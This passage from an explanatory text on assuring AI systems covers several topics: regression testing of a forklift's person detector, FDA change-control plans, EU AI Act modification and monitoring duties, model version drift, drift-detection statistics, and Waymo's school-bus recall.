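The team then classifies the proposed change and lists the tests to repeat. Fixed rules for when to retest are safer than relying on someone's impression that a change is minor. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a frozen set of tests, drawn from core tasks and past failures. These tests run automatically whenever someone changes the language model, the prompt templates or the search method, or makes a major update to the documents. The new outputs can differ in wording from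 the old ones. The team checks them for new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of sensitive data, then accepts the change or returns to the old version.

Engineers call these regression tests. A regression is something that a system used to do correctly and now gets wrong. The tests need a limit for each condition as well as for the average. Suppose the supplier retrains the forklift's detector, with these results:

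| Light | Share of encounters | Old miss rate | New miss rate | Old misses per 100,000 encounters | New misses per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 47.5 | 19 |
| Low | 5% | 1% | 1.4% | 50 | 70 |
| All | 100% | 0.0975% | 0.089% | 97.5 | 89 |

The new version misses 9% fewer people overall but 40% more in low light. Its overall miss rate is lower only if less than about 7% of encounters happen in low light. On a shift where half of them do, the miss rate would rise from 0.525% to 0.71%.

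A limit on the miss rate in low light would catch this, if the team runs enough trials. To rule out a rate of 1.5% or more, the team could test 3,200 low-light encounters and accept the new version only if it misses no more than 36 people. A version with a 1.5% miss rate would pass less than 5% of the time, and one as good as the old version would pass about 79% of the time. The retrained version, at 1.4%, would pass about 10% of the time. A single forklift would need more than seven years to meet 3,200 people in low light, so the team has to stage most of the encounters or use recorded video.

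Recorded video also lets the team test both versions on the same encounters. Suppose the old version misses 32 of the 3,200 people and the new one misses 45, including 25 whom both miss. The new version then misses 20 people the old one detected and detects 7 the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. If the team had tested each version on different people, the same gap of 13 misses could easily be due to chance.

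If developers train on the failures in a frozen test set, the set is no longer separate from the training data. The team can instead tell developers what kinds of failure it found without sharing the videos.

If the new version passes, the team releases it to a few sites. This pilot can reveal a slow chip or a dirty lens, but it's too small to confirm a low miss rate. Five forklifts running day and night for four weeks meet 3,360 people. The old version would miss 3.3 of them on average and the new one 3.0, which is too small a difference to detect. The pilot is much better at measuring needless stops, because it covers 420 shifts and the purpose statement allows one stop per shift. The team can also run the new detector silently beside the old one, which still controls the brakes, and review every encounter on which they disagree, though this won't reveal people whom both detectors miss.

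The team also needs to be able to return to the old model. It should keep that model, its threshold and its settings together, decide in advance which events will trigger a return, and practise the return at one site. The old detector may not work with a new camera, so a team that changes both at once may have to keep the old cameras as well. Restoring the old model also does not undo some effects of the new one, such as changes the delivery agent made to bookings.

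### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

A manufacturer of medical devices generally needs authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a device and to make changes that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. This makes it slow and expensive to retrain a device's AI model frequently. A December 2022 law therefore allows the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

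The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The details here follow the December 2024 edition. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) summarise the newer edition in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* and describe the same three parts and six sets of examples. The guidance is not binding, but manufacturers must follow a plan once it is authorised.

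- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. It states how often they will happen, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every device will receive the same change or some sites will get their own.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the criteria for acceptance in advance.
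- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

Under the protocol, manufacturers compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. If the forklift team compared only with the last version and allowed the low-light miss rate to rise by 0.1 percentage points each time, five updates could raise it from 1% to 1.5% without failing a test.

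If a new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable for a cause such as a broken test computer, though a careful manufacturer would list such causes before the first test.

A plan can't include changes to the device's intended use, and the FDA expects most changes to its indications, such as the condition or patients it is for, to be left out too. The plan also doesn't cover a listed change that the manufacturer makes by a method other than the one in the plan. In most such cases the manufacturer needs a new authorisation. If it departs from the plan without one, the device generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded", and selling it is illegal. The manufacturer usually needs authorisation to amend the plan, too.

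In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive care software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity, the share of real cases that the model detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. In one scenario, the retrained model raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within the margin, so the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users and releases it.

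In another scenario, retraining leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. It wants to advertise this, which requires a new authorisation. The plan contains no method for testing predictions, and the existing results concern patients who were already becoming unstable. A forklift supplier would be in the same position if it found that its detector could also predict which way a person was about to walk.

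A third example concerns software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains the model for the group of patients named in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the equivalent of a test oracle) from the one in the protocol. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application, even though the plan included the change.

### How manufacturers use these plans

Twenty-eight of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of them were radiology devices. The FDA issued its final guidance near the end of that year, so the share may have risen since. The figure counts only plans that manufacturers obtained and doesn't measure how many updates they made or whether patients benefited.

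Fibresolve, software for diagnosing the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a real example of a product updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. Before release, the developers also checked that it was no worse than the previous version within patient subgroups.

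The plans can't cover changes that nobody foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, a paper on a proposal to add them to EU device law, notes that developers of innovative AI devices often can't anticipate their changes when they apply. It adds that manufacturers often leave a model unchanged after it goes on sale because of the cost of a new assessment. This avoids the risk of a bad update, but the model may become less accurate as patients and clinical practice change.

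### Purpose and substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, also connects testing to purpose. Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider that limits the forklift to the main hall in its manual but advertises it for the yard therefore creates doubt about its purpose.

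Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification if it happens after the system goes on the market, the provider did not plan it in the original assessment, and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. Article 43 exempts changes to a learning system that the provider determined in advance and documented. This exemption resembles the FDA's approach.

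The Act gives much less detail than the FDA does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define these changes. An authority may later reject a plan that says only "periodic retraining to improve performance". The limits and test methods of an FDA plan would be a sensible model for a more precise text.

Article 25 decides who is responsible when someone other than the provider makes the change. A deployer, such as the warehouse that uses the forklift, takes on the provider's duties in any of three cases:

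- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Suppose the forklift counts as high-risk, and the warehouse retrains the detector on its own photographs for use in the yard. The warehouse would become the provider of the modified forklift, because it has changed both the system and its purpose. If it uses the unmodified forklift in the yard, it is less clear whether it becomes the provider, because the definition of a substantial modification refers to a change to the system. The warehouse would at least violate its duty to follow the instructions for use.

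The third case also covers general-purpose systems. If the warehouse uses a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, which the Act lists as a high-risk use, it can become the provider of a high-risk system without changing any software. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the necessary information, unless it clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A warehouse that ignores such a statement could have all the duties of a provider without most of the documentation it needs to fulfil them.

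### Measured changes between versions of a model

Suppliers of general-purpose models sell the same model for thousands of uses, so they can't test it for each one. The warehouse has to write a purpose statement for its delivery agent and test the model together with the agent's instructions and tools. It also has little control over updates, because suppliers retire old models on published schedules and customers then have to move to a newer one or lose access.

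Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured what such a move can change. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 public test questions, repeating each question 50 times per model. For each question, the requests differed only in the model's name. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and a statistical test showed that the change was unlikely to be due to chance. As a check, they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times and found no reliable changes with this method.

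| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
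| | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade improved performance on some questions and worsened it on others, whether the average rose or fell. With GPT-5.5, the average instruction-following score rose by 1.9 points, but the model became reliably worse at 25 of the 300 tasks, so the product would have been worse for a customer whose work resembled those 25.

The next upgrade's decline in following instructions was almost entirely due to formatting. Under a looser scoring rule that allows small differences in layout, the 3.9-point drop shrinks to 0.04 points. A person reading the answers might not notice any decline, but a booking system that accepts dates in only one format would reject dates written any other way.

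These percentages would probably be lower for routine work. Xu and Wu chose tests with many questions that the models sometimes get right and sometimes wrong, because better-known tests left too little room for change. On the other hand, their 20-point threshold excludes drops that would matter a lot to the warehouse. If the delivery agent went from succeeding in all 50 runs of a task to succeeding in 41, the method would not count the task as reliably worse.

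Other measurements support this, with large differences between tasks. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) examined whether Anthropic's models keep doctests (small tests inside the documentation of Python code) when they write a program. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 kept none, and Haiku 4.5 kept all. A team that moved from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 would have lost its tests even if the code was correct.

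*The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. When Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced 3.7 Flash, the regression rate was 2.3% with one prompt. Another prompt produced much higher rates in nearly all the model families tested. An update that a supplier calls minor may therefore be minor for one customer's prompt but not for another's. Some early Llama models had low regression rates because they often failed to give a valid score, which left them less ability to lose.

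### Pinning a version or testing again

A customer can pin a version, so that its software requests one named model instead of the supplier's latest. This prevents surprises when a new version comes out and keeps earlier test results relevant for longer. But the supplier can still retire the pinned version, and the customer misses improvements until it switches. Pinning also doesn't stop the customer's own tools, documents and requests from changing.

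A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, since the supplier may alter the software or computers that run it. In a small manual test of Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day, but one written the next day failed a test for safe encoding. The paper suggests an unannounced change to the supplier's infrastructure as the cause, but a single failure could also be ordinary variation between runs.

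The alternative is to repeat an acceptance test on a schedule and before every planned move to a new version. A test with more tasks can detect smaller drops in reliability. Suppose the delivery agent normally succeeds at 95% of tasks, and the warehouse gives it 180 different tasks and allows up to 14 failures. An unchanged agent would fail this test about 4% of the time, and an agent whose success rate had dropped to 90% would fail it about 80% of the time. At 20 tasks a day, the test takes nine days, so a bad update could affect customers for more than a week before the test is finished.

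The warehouse also has to run each task more than once on both versions to find out which tasks have become worse. Xu and Wu cite an earlier study of smaller open models in which testers who ran each question once missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

Pinning and testing work best together, because a pinned version gives the warehouse time to test its successor while both are still available. Regulators have only begun to consider what to require when a supplier updates a model inside someone else's product. An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 raises the possibility that manufacturers should monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance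 nor policy. A customer can already ask for a contract that provides for advance notice of retirements and a period in which both versions run. If the supplier refuses, running an open model on the customer's own computers is the surest way to keep a version, but the customer must then maintain it and fix its security problems.

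## Monitoring a system in use and responding to drift

A model that nobody updates can still become less reliable, because the people, light and goods around it change. Engineers call this drift. The warehouse can't rerun its acceptance tests every week, so it has to look for drift in the data the forklift produces while it works. This data usually doesn't include the correct answers. For example, the forklift's computer logs every person the detector registers but has no record of the people it misses.

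### Three kinds of change

Drift can change how often each input (such as a camera image) occurs, how often each correct output (such as "person in the path") occurs, or which output is correct for a given input.

| What changes | Forklift example | Visible without correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, P(X) | The warehouse dims its lamps, so more encounters happen in low light | Yes, from the images or a light meter |
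| The frequency of outcomes, P(Y) | In a busy season, twice as many people enter the path | Only indirectly, if the detector's error rates stay the same |
| The relation between them, P(Y given X) | The warehouse widens the forklift's lane, so a person at the edge of the same image now counts as in the path | No |

In the busy season, the detector still misses 1 person in 1,000. But with two people an hour, it misses someone every three weeks instead of every six.

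A hospital example shows why the frequency of outcomes is hard to read from a model's outputs. Suppose a sepsis model catches 60% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 5% of the others (again, made-up figures). Then

> share flagged = 0.60 × share with sepsis + 0.05 × share without

If 5% of patients have sepsis, the model flags 7.75% of all patients. One winter, it flags 10.5%. If its error rates are unchanged, sepsis has become twice as common. But the same rise would occur if sepsis were still at 5% and the model had started to wrongly flag 7.9% of patients without sepsis. The hospital can't tell from the number of alerts alone whether more patients have sepsis or the model has become less accurate.

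### The population stability index

In banking, the most common measure of a change in inputs is the population stability index, or PSI. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace it to a 1994 work by Edward Lewis on credit scoring. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the reference data into groups and record the share of each, *p*₀.
2. Record the share of each group in the recent data, *p*.
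3. For each group, calculate (*p* − *p*₀) × ln(*p* / *p*₀).
4. Add up the results.

Suppose the share of the forklift's encounters that happen in low light rises from 5% to 25%:

| Light | Reference share | Recent share | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 25% | 0.20 × ln(0.25 / 0.05) | 0.32 |
| Good | 95% | 75% | −0.20 × ln(0.75 / 0.95) | 0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.37 |

In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a value above 0.25 may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. The forklift's 0.37 would therefore set off an alarm. But 0.25 is only a convention, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, puts the limit for a significant change at 0.2. Yurdakul (2018) points out in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* that people use the usual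 limits without regard to how often they produce false alarms or miss real changes.

A fixed limit also does not adjust for the amount of data. The appropriate limit falls as the sample grows and rises with the number of groups, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). If nothing has changed and the reference data are plentiful, the index averages roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of recent records. With ten groups and 50 recent records, chance alone produces an average of roughly 0.18. Potgieter and colleagues note that a single borrower can push the index past its limit in a small loan portfolio, while large shifts may go undetected in a portfolio of more than a million.

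For the forklift, the main problem is that the index isn't tied to the harm. If low-light encounters rise from 5% to 10%, the PSI is only 0.04, which counts as no change. Yet the detector then misses about 1 person in 690, more than the 1 in 1,000 its purpose statement allows. The index doesn't pass 0.25 until about 21% of encounters are in low light, when the detector misses about 1 person in 400.

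The PSI can also set off the alarm when the detector is missing far fewer people. If the warehouse installs better lamps and low-light encounters fall from 25% to 5%, the PSI is again 0.37, because the formula gives the same result in both directions. The team would do better to put the measured share of low light into its weighted average of miss rates and base the alarm on that average.

### Two-sample tests

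A two-sample test accounts for the amount of data. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, the team picks one feature, such as the brightness of the image at each encounter. For every level of brightness, it calculates the shares of reference images and recent images that are darker. The test statistic is the largest difference between these two shares. If chance would produce a gap at least this large less than 5% of the time, the team treats the inputs as changed.

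A week of continuous work gives 168 encounters. With that many, and a very large reference set, the gap has to exceed about 0.10 for the test to detect a change. The rise in low light from 5% to 25% produces a gap of about 0.20, so the weekly test would probably detect it. A single day gives only 24 encounters, which raises the threshold to about 0.27, so a daily test would usually miss the change.

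To compare many features at once, engineers can train a second model to distinguish recent inputs from reference inputs. If it does no better than chance on examples not used in training, the two sets are probably similar. This method can detect unusual combinations, such as dark images with many crouching people, even if darkness and crouching are each as common as before.

Repeating any of these tests produces false alarms. A team that checks 14 independent features every day, each at the 5% level, will get at least one false alarm on about half of all days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which makes false alarms rarer but small real changes harder to detect.

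Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by drawing a daily batch of records for 30 days from a public dataset on people's incomes. Nothing changed in that time, so every alarm was false. The numbers below are averages over five repetitions, with a PSI alarm limit of 0.2.

| Records per day | Days with a false alarm: PSI | KS test | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
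| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Singh then gradually shifted the ages in the data by up to 20 years. The KS test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift and the second model on up to 46%. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, had very few false alarms but also detected almost none of the drift, so a detector with few false alarms may just be insensitive.

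The KS test results look too good. At the 5% level, even a single feature should cause a false alarm on an average of 1.5 days out of 30, and 14 features should cause far more. The alarm rule was probably stricter than the paper describes. Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed results are identical with and without it. The finding about the PSI and small batches is much better supported.

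### Detectors that track errors

If correct answers arrive while the system is in use, the team can track its errors directly. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a well-known method for this that Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007. For the warehouse's delivery agent, it would work like this:

1. Record each task as 0 if the agent succeeds and 1 if it fails, and add the result to a window of recent results.
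2. Try different ways of cutting the window into an older part with *n*₀ results and a newer part with *n*₁.
3. For each cut, compare the difference between the two failure rates with the threshold ε.
4. If the difference exceeds the threshold, report a change and discard the older results. Otherwise, keep them and let the window grow.

In the basic version, the threshold is

> ε = √( ln(4*n* / δ) / (2*m*) ), where 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁

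*n* is the total number of results in the window, and δ sets the risk of a false alarm that the team accepts. With 500 results on each side and δ at 5%, the threshold is 15 percentage points. An agent that used to succeed at 95% of tasks would have to drop below 80% to trigger an alarm. At 20 tasks a day, the newer 500 results take 25 days to collect. Practical versions use a tighter threshold for rare errors, but they still need enough failures to compare.

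The forklift fails too rarely for this. Even if someone noticed every miss, the team would probably need months to tell that dimmer lamps had raised the miss rate.

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) tested drift detectors on streams of 20,000 records, with a change halfway through all but the control streams. Oda ran each kind of stream ten times. ADWIN, which tracks errors, had a false alarm rate of 0.18 and missed 60% of the changes in one kind of stream. DDM, which also tracks errors, raised an alarm in 80% of the runs without a change. A detector that monitored only inputs had no false alarms, but it missed every change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

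Oda's own detector compares both the inputs and the relation, and comparing the relation requires correct answers. It made no mistakes, but the test for false alarms had only 40 runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. The streams were also mostly artificial and changed abruptly, which is easier to detect than a slow decline.

The study also found that retraining raised accuracy from 60.4% to 86.2% in one kind of stream where the relation changed. When only the inputs changed, retraining with 2,000 labelled examples raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, so Oda recommends keeping the existing model in that case. That is sensible if the model handles the new inputs about as well as the old ones, but the forklift's detector doesn't. Dimming the lamps changes the images but not their correct labels, yet the miss rate nearly triples, so the warehouse has to respond.

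*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) reports false alarm rates between 68% and 99% on two real data streams when drift detectors had their alarm thresholds set on records in random order and then ran on records in their natural order, with no fault added. Some of these alarms were probably responses to real drift already in the data. Setting the thresholds on records in their natural order removed the alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the faults that the researchers had added. A team should therefore test its detector on a few months of its own past records, in order, before connecting any action to an alarm.

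### Late, sampled and missing labels

In medicine, the correct answers, or labels, are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable" after deployment, according to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025). A delay in the labels delays the alarm by the same amount. Oda's detector needed about 1,300 records to detect a change in the relation when labels arrived immediately, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. According to *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of monitoring methods, methods that need labels are better suited to periodic audits than to real-time monitoring.

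The forklift's encounters get labeled only if someone watches the video. A random sample of 1,000 encounters will contain about one miss, which is too few to show whether the miss rate has changed. In 1,000 low-light encounters, about 10 misses are normal, and 20 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A supplier with 30 forklifts in similar warehouses could collect these encounters in about four weeks. The team then weights the results by how often each kind of light occurs. The sample has to come from the full video, not from the detector's own log.

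Some methods select which examples to label during monitoring. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) presents one for gradual change and tests it on data including yearbook portraits from several decades. Such a method can reduce the number of labels needed, but the team should still label some examples at random, in case the errors are in examples the method wouldn't select.

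Other methods estimate performance without any new labels. One reweights old test results by how often each kind of input now occurs, as the forklift team does for light. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this works only if the relation between inputs and correct outputs is unchanged. According to the same study, most research has made strong assumptions about the source of a change. In practice, different kinds of change may well happen at the same time, such as a new group of customers and a dirty lens.

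Another method uses the model's own confidence. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) includes this version, called the difference of confidences, among its baselines:

> estimated error = error in the old test + (average confidence in the old test − average confidence now)

One way to estimate a model's current error rate without labels is to add the drop in its average confidence to its earlier error rate. If the error rate was 2% and average confidence has dropped from 97% to 94%, the estimate is 5%. But a detector that is 99% sure a crouching worker is a sack of flour raises its average confidence while making the error, which lowers the estimate. Estimates without labels are only feasible with extra assumptions about the change in the data, according to *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of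 Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024). They are useful for deciding when to label a new sample, but too weak to justify keeping a dangerous machine in service.

### Deciding the response in advance

A team that waits for an alarm before deciding what to do will be under pressure to keep the system running. The forklift's supplier and the warehouse could agree on these rules beforehand:

| Signal | Who is told | Restriction | Evidence for a return |
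|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs have changed, but the estimated miss rate is still within the limit | The maintenance engineer | None | Not needed |
| The estimated miss rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 | The warehouse manager and the supplier, on the same day | No automatic driving in dim aisles | Repaired lamps and two weeks of normal light readings |
| Three confirmed misses within four weeks | The same people, and other customers with the same version | A person drives the forklift | A known cause and new trials in the conditions of the misses |
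| The forklift touches a person | The same people, and the authorities where the law requires it | All forklifts with this version stop | A corrected version that has passed the tests for any update |
| The light readings or camera logs stop arriving | The maintenance engineer | The forklift slows to a crawl | Working logs and a review of the missing period |

It is hard to choose how many misses should trigger a restriction. At the original miss rate, a forklift in continuous use would have three or more misses in about 3% of four-week periods. If the rate nearly tripled, the forklift would still reach three misses in only about 30% of those periods. A one-miss rule would stop a normal forklift every six weeks. The team should therefore investigate each miss, whether or not it triggers a restriction, and put more weight on the light readings, which change much sooner.

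The fact that an alarm has stopped isn't enough reason to return a system to full use. A forklift that no longer enters dim aisles will record normal light levels even if nobody has repaired the lamps, so the team has to measure the light in those aisles separately before sending it back.

Slowing down and stopping are both fallbacks, which are simpler or safer behaviours for when a system can't safely continue as normal. Stopping can also cause problems. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis froze because the traffic lights were out, and blocked other cars. A forklift that stops in front of a fire exit causes a similar problem, so the plan has to cover where it stops and who moves it.

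Restricting the conditions in which a system is used is often better than taking it out of service entirely. Waymo has done this in two recalls that the US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), acknowledged. In one, the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while still developing a permanent remedy. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could update the software.

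Automatic retraining can adapt a model to drift without anyone's help, but every retrained model needs new tests. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, also warns that new data consist mostly of common cases, so the model may get worse at rare ones.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that displays its stop signals. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. The cars already had features to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and one of these features depended on those predictions. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes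 calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. They began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November, eight weeks after the first case. In December, Waymo formally recalled the software of 3,067 cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

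People outside the company noticed the problem too. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about a case in Atlanta, also on 22 September, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA (2025) thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that cameras on school buses in Austin recorded the violations. These cameras were valuable because they provided an accurate record that didn't depend on Waymo's software.

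The correction did not end the violations. The Austin school district counted five violations after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars may not have had the new software yet. By late January 2026, at least four had occurred since the update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, gives preliminary findings on a later case with a different immediate cause in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past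 the extended stop arms. Correcting the software's priorities could not prevent this, because the car acted on a person's wrong answer. Tests of the corrected system should have included the remote assistants.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That suggests an improvement, but citations cover only the violations that someone recorded and pursued, and those eight months include the summer holidays. To measure the improvement, investigators would need the numbers of school-bus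 encounters and violations before and after the correction.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to stop driving while its school buses were operating. Waymo refused, arguing that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, who it said committed over 10,000 school bus violations a year in the district. That comparison may be fair, but it doesn't show whether the correction worked. A pause during school bus hours would have kept the cars away from the one situation in which they were known to fail. Waymo later accepted similar restrictions for bad weather and freeways, and it probably should have done so here until it had evidence that the correction held.

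### The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act

EU law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. Under Article 72 of the AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, providers must set up and document a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use the data to check that it still complies with the Act. Under the Act's definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, the purpose of this monitoring is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action.

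A forklift supplier that only waited for complaints would hardly meet such a duty. The duty falls on the supplier, but the warehouse has the light readings and near-miss reports. Article 72 mentions that deployers may provide data, so the supplier should set out the details in its sales contract, including how quickly the warehouse must report a near miss.

The quoted paragraphs set no alarm limits and leave the choice of measurements to the provider. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, instead give the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the monitoring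 duty for high-risk AI covered by certain EU product laws, 13 months before the guidance is due. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, also amends the EU's Machinery Regulation, so a forklift supplier has to check which of the two laws its monitoring plan must satisfy.

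## Deciding how dependable a safety function must be

The forklift's purpose statement allows its detector to miss 1 person in 1,000. Tests and monitoring can show whether the detector meets that limit. Whether the limit is low enough depends on how badly a miss could hurt someone and on what else protects them.

Engineers decide this using functional safety, the discipline concerned with systems that detect a dangerous situation and act to make it safe. Each such action is called a safety function. The forklift's is to stop for a person in its path. The general standard is IEC 61508, first published in 1998, with the current edition dating from 2010. Many industries have their own standards based on it.

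### From a hazard to a requirement

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, describes risk through three questions: what could go wrong, how often it happens, and what the consequences are. The team asks them about the forklift without its stop function, because it wants to find out how much protection the forklift needs. Without it, the forklift would sooner or later crush someone against a shelf. The team then estimates how many people are exposed, how many can get out of the way, and how severe the injuries would be. These figures are again made up:

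| Step | Assumption | Serious injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | One person an hour enters the path | |
| Avoidance | Half of them fail to step clear | |
| Severity | 1 in 5 collisions causes a serious injury | 0.1 |
| Other measures | With a warning lamp, only 1 person in 8 fails to step clear | 0.025 |
| Tolerable risk | One serious injury in 100 million hours | 0.00000001 |

Dividing 0.025 by the tolerable rate gives 2.5 million, the factor by which the stop function must still reduce the risk. It may therefore fail for at most 1 person in 2.5 million. At one encounter an hour, that is at most one failure in 2.5 million hours.

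Authorities, companies or society have to choose the tolerable rate, because engineers can't calculate it. The rate in the table would mean one serious injury every 50 years in a fleet of 1,000 forklifts that each run 2,000 hours a year.

The team should also look for ways to rely less on the stop function. IEC 61508 ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users last. If the warehouse moved a walkway so that only one person entered the path per eight-hour shift, the detector could miss about 1 in 310,000 people and still meet the same target.

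Many teams don't have such figures and use grades instead. In ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, severity, exposure and avoidance each have two grades, and the combination determines which of five performance levels, from a to e, is required. A serious injury with brief, infrequent exposure and little chance of escape calls for level d.

### The safety integrity levels

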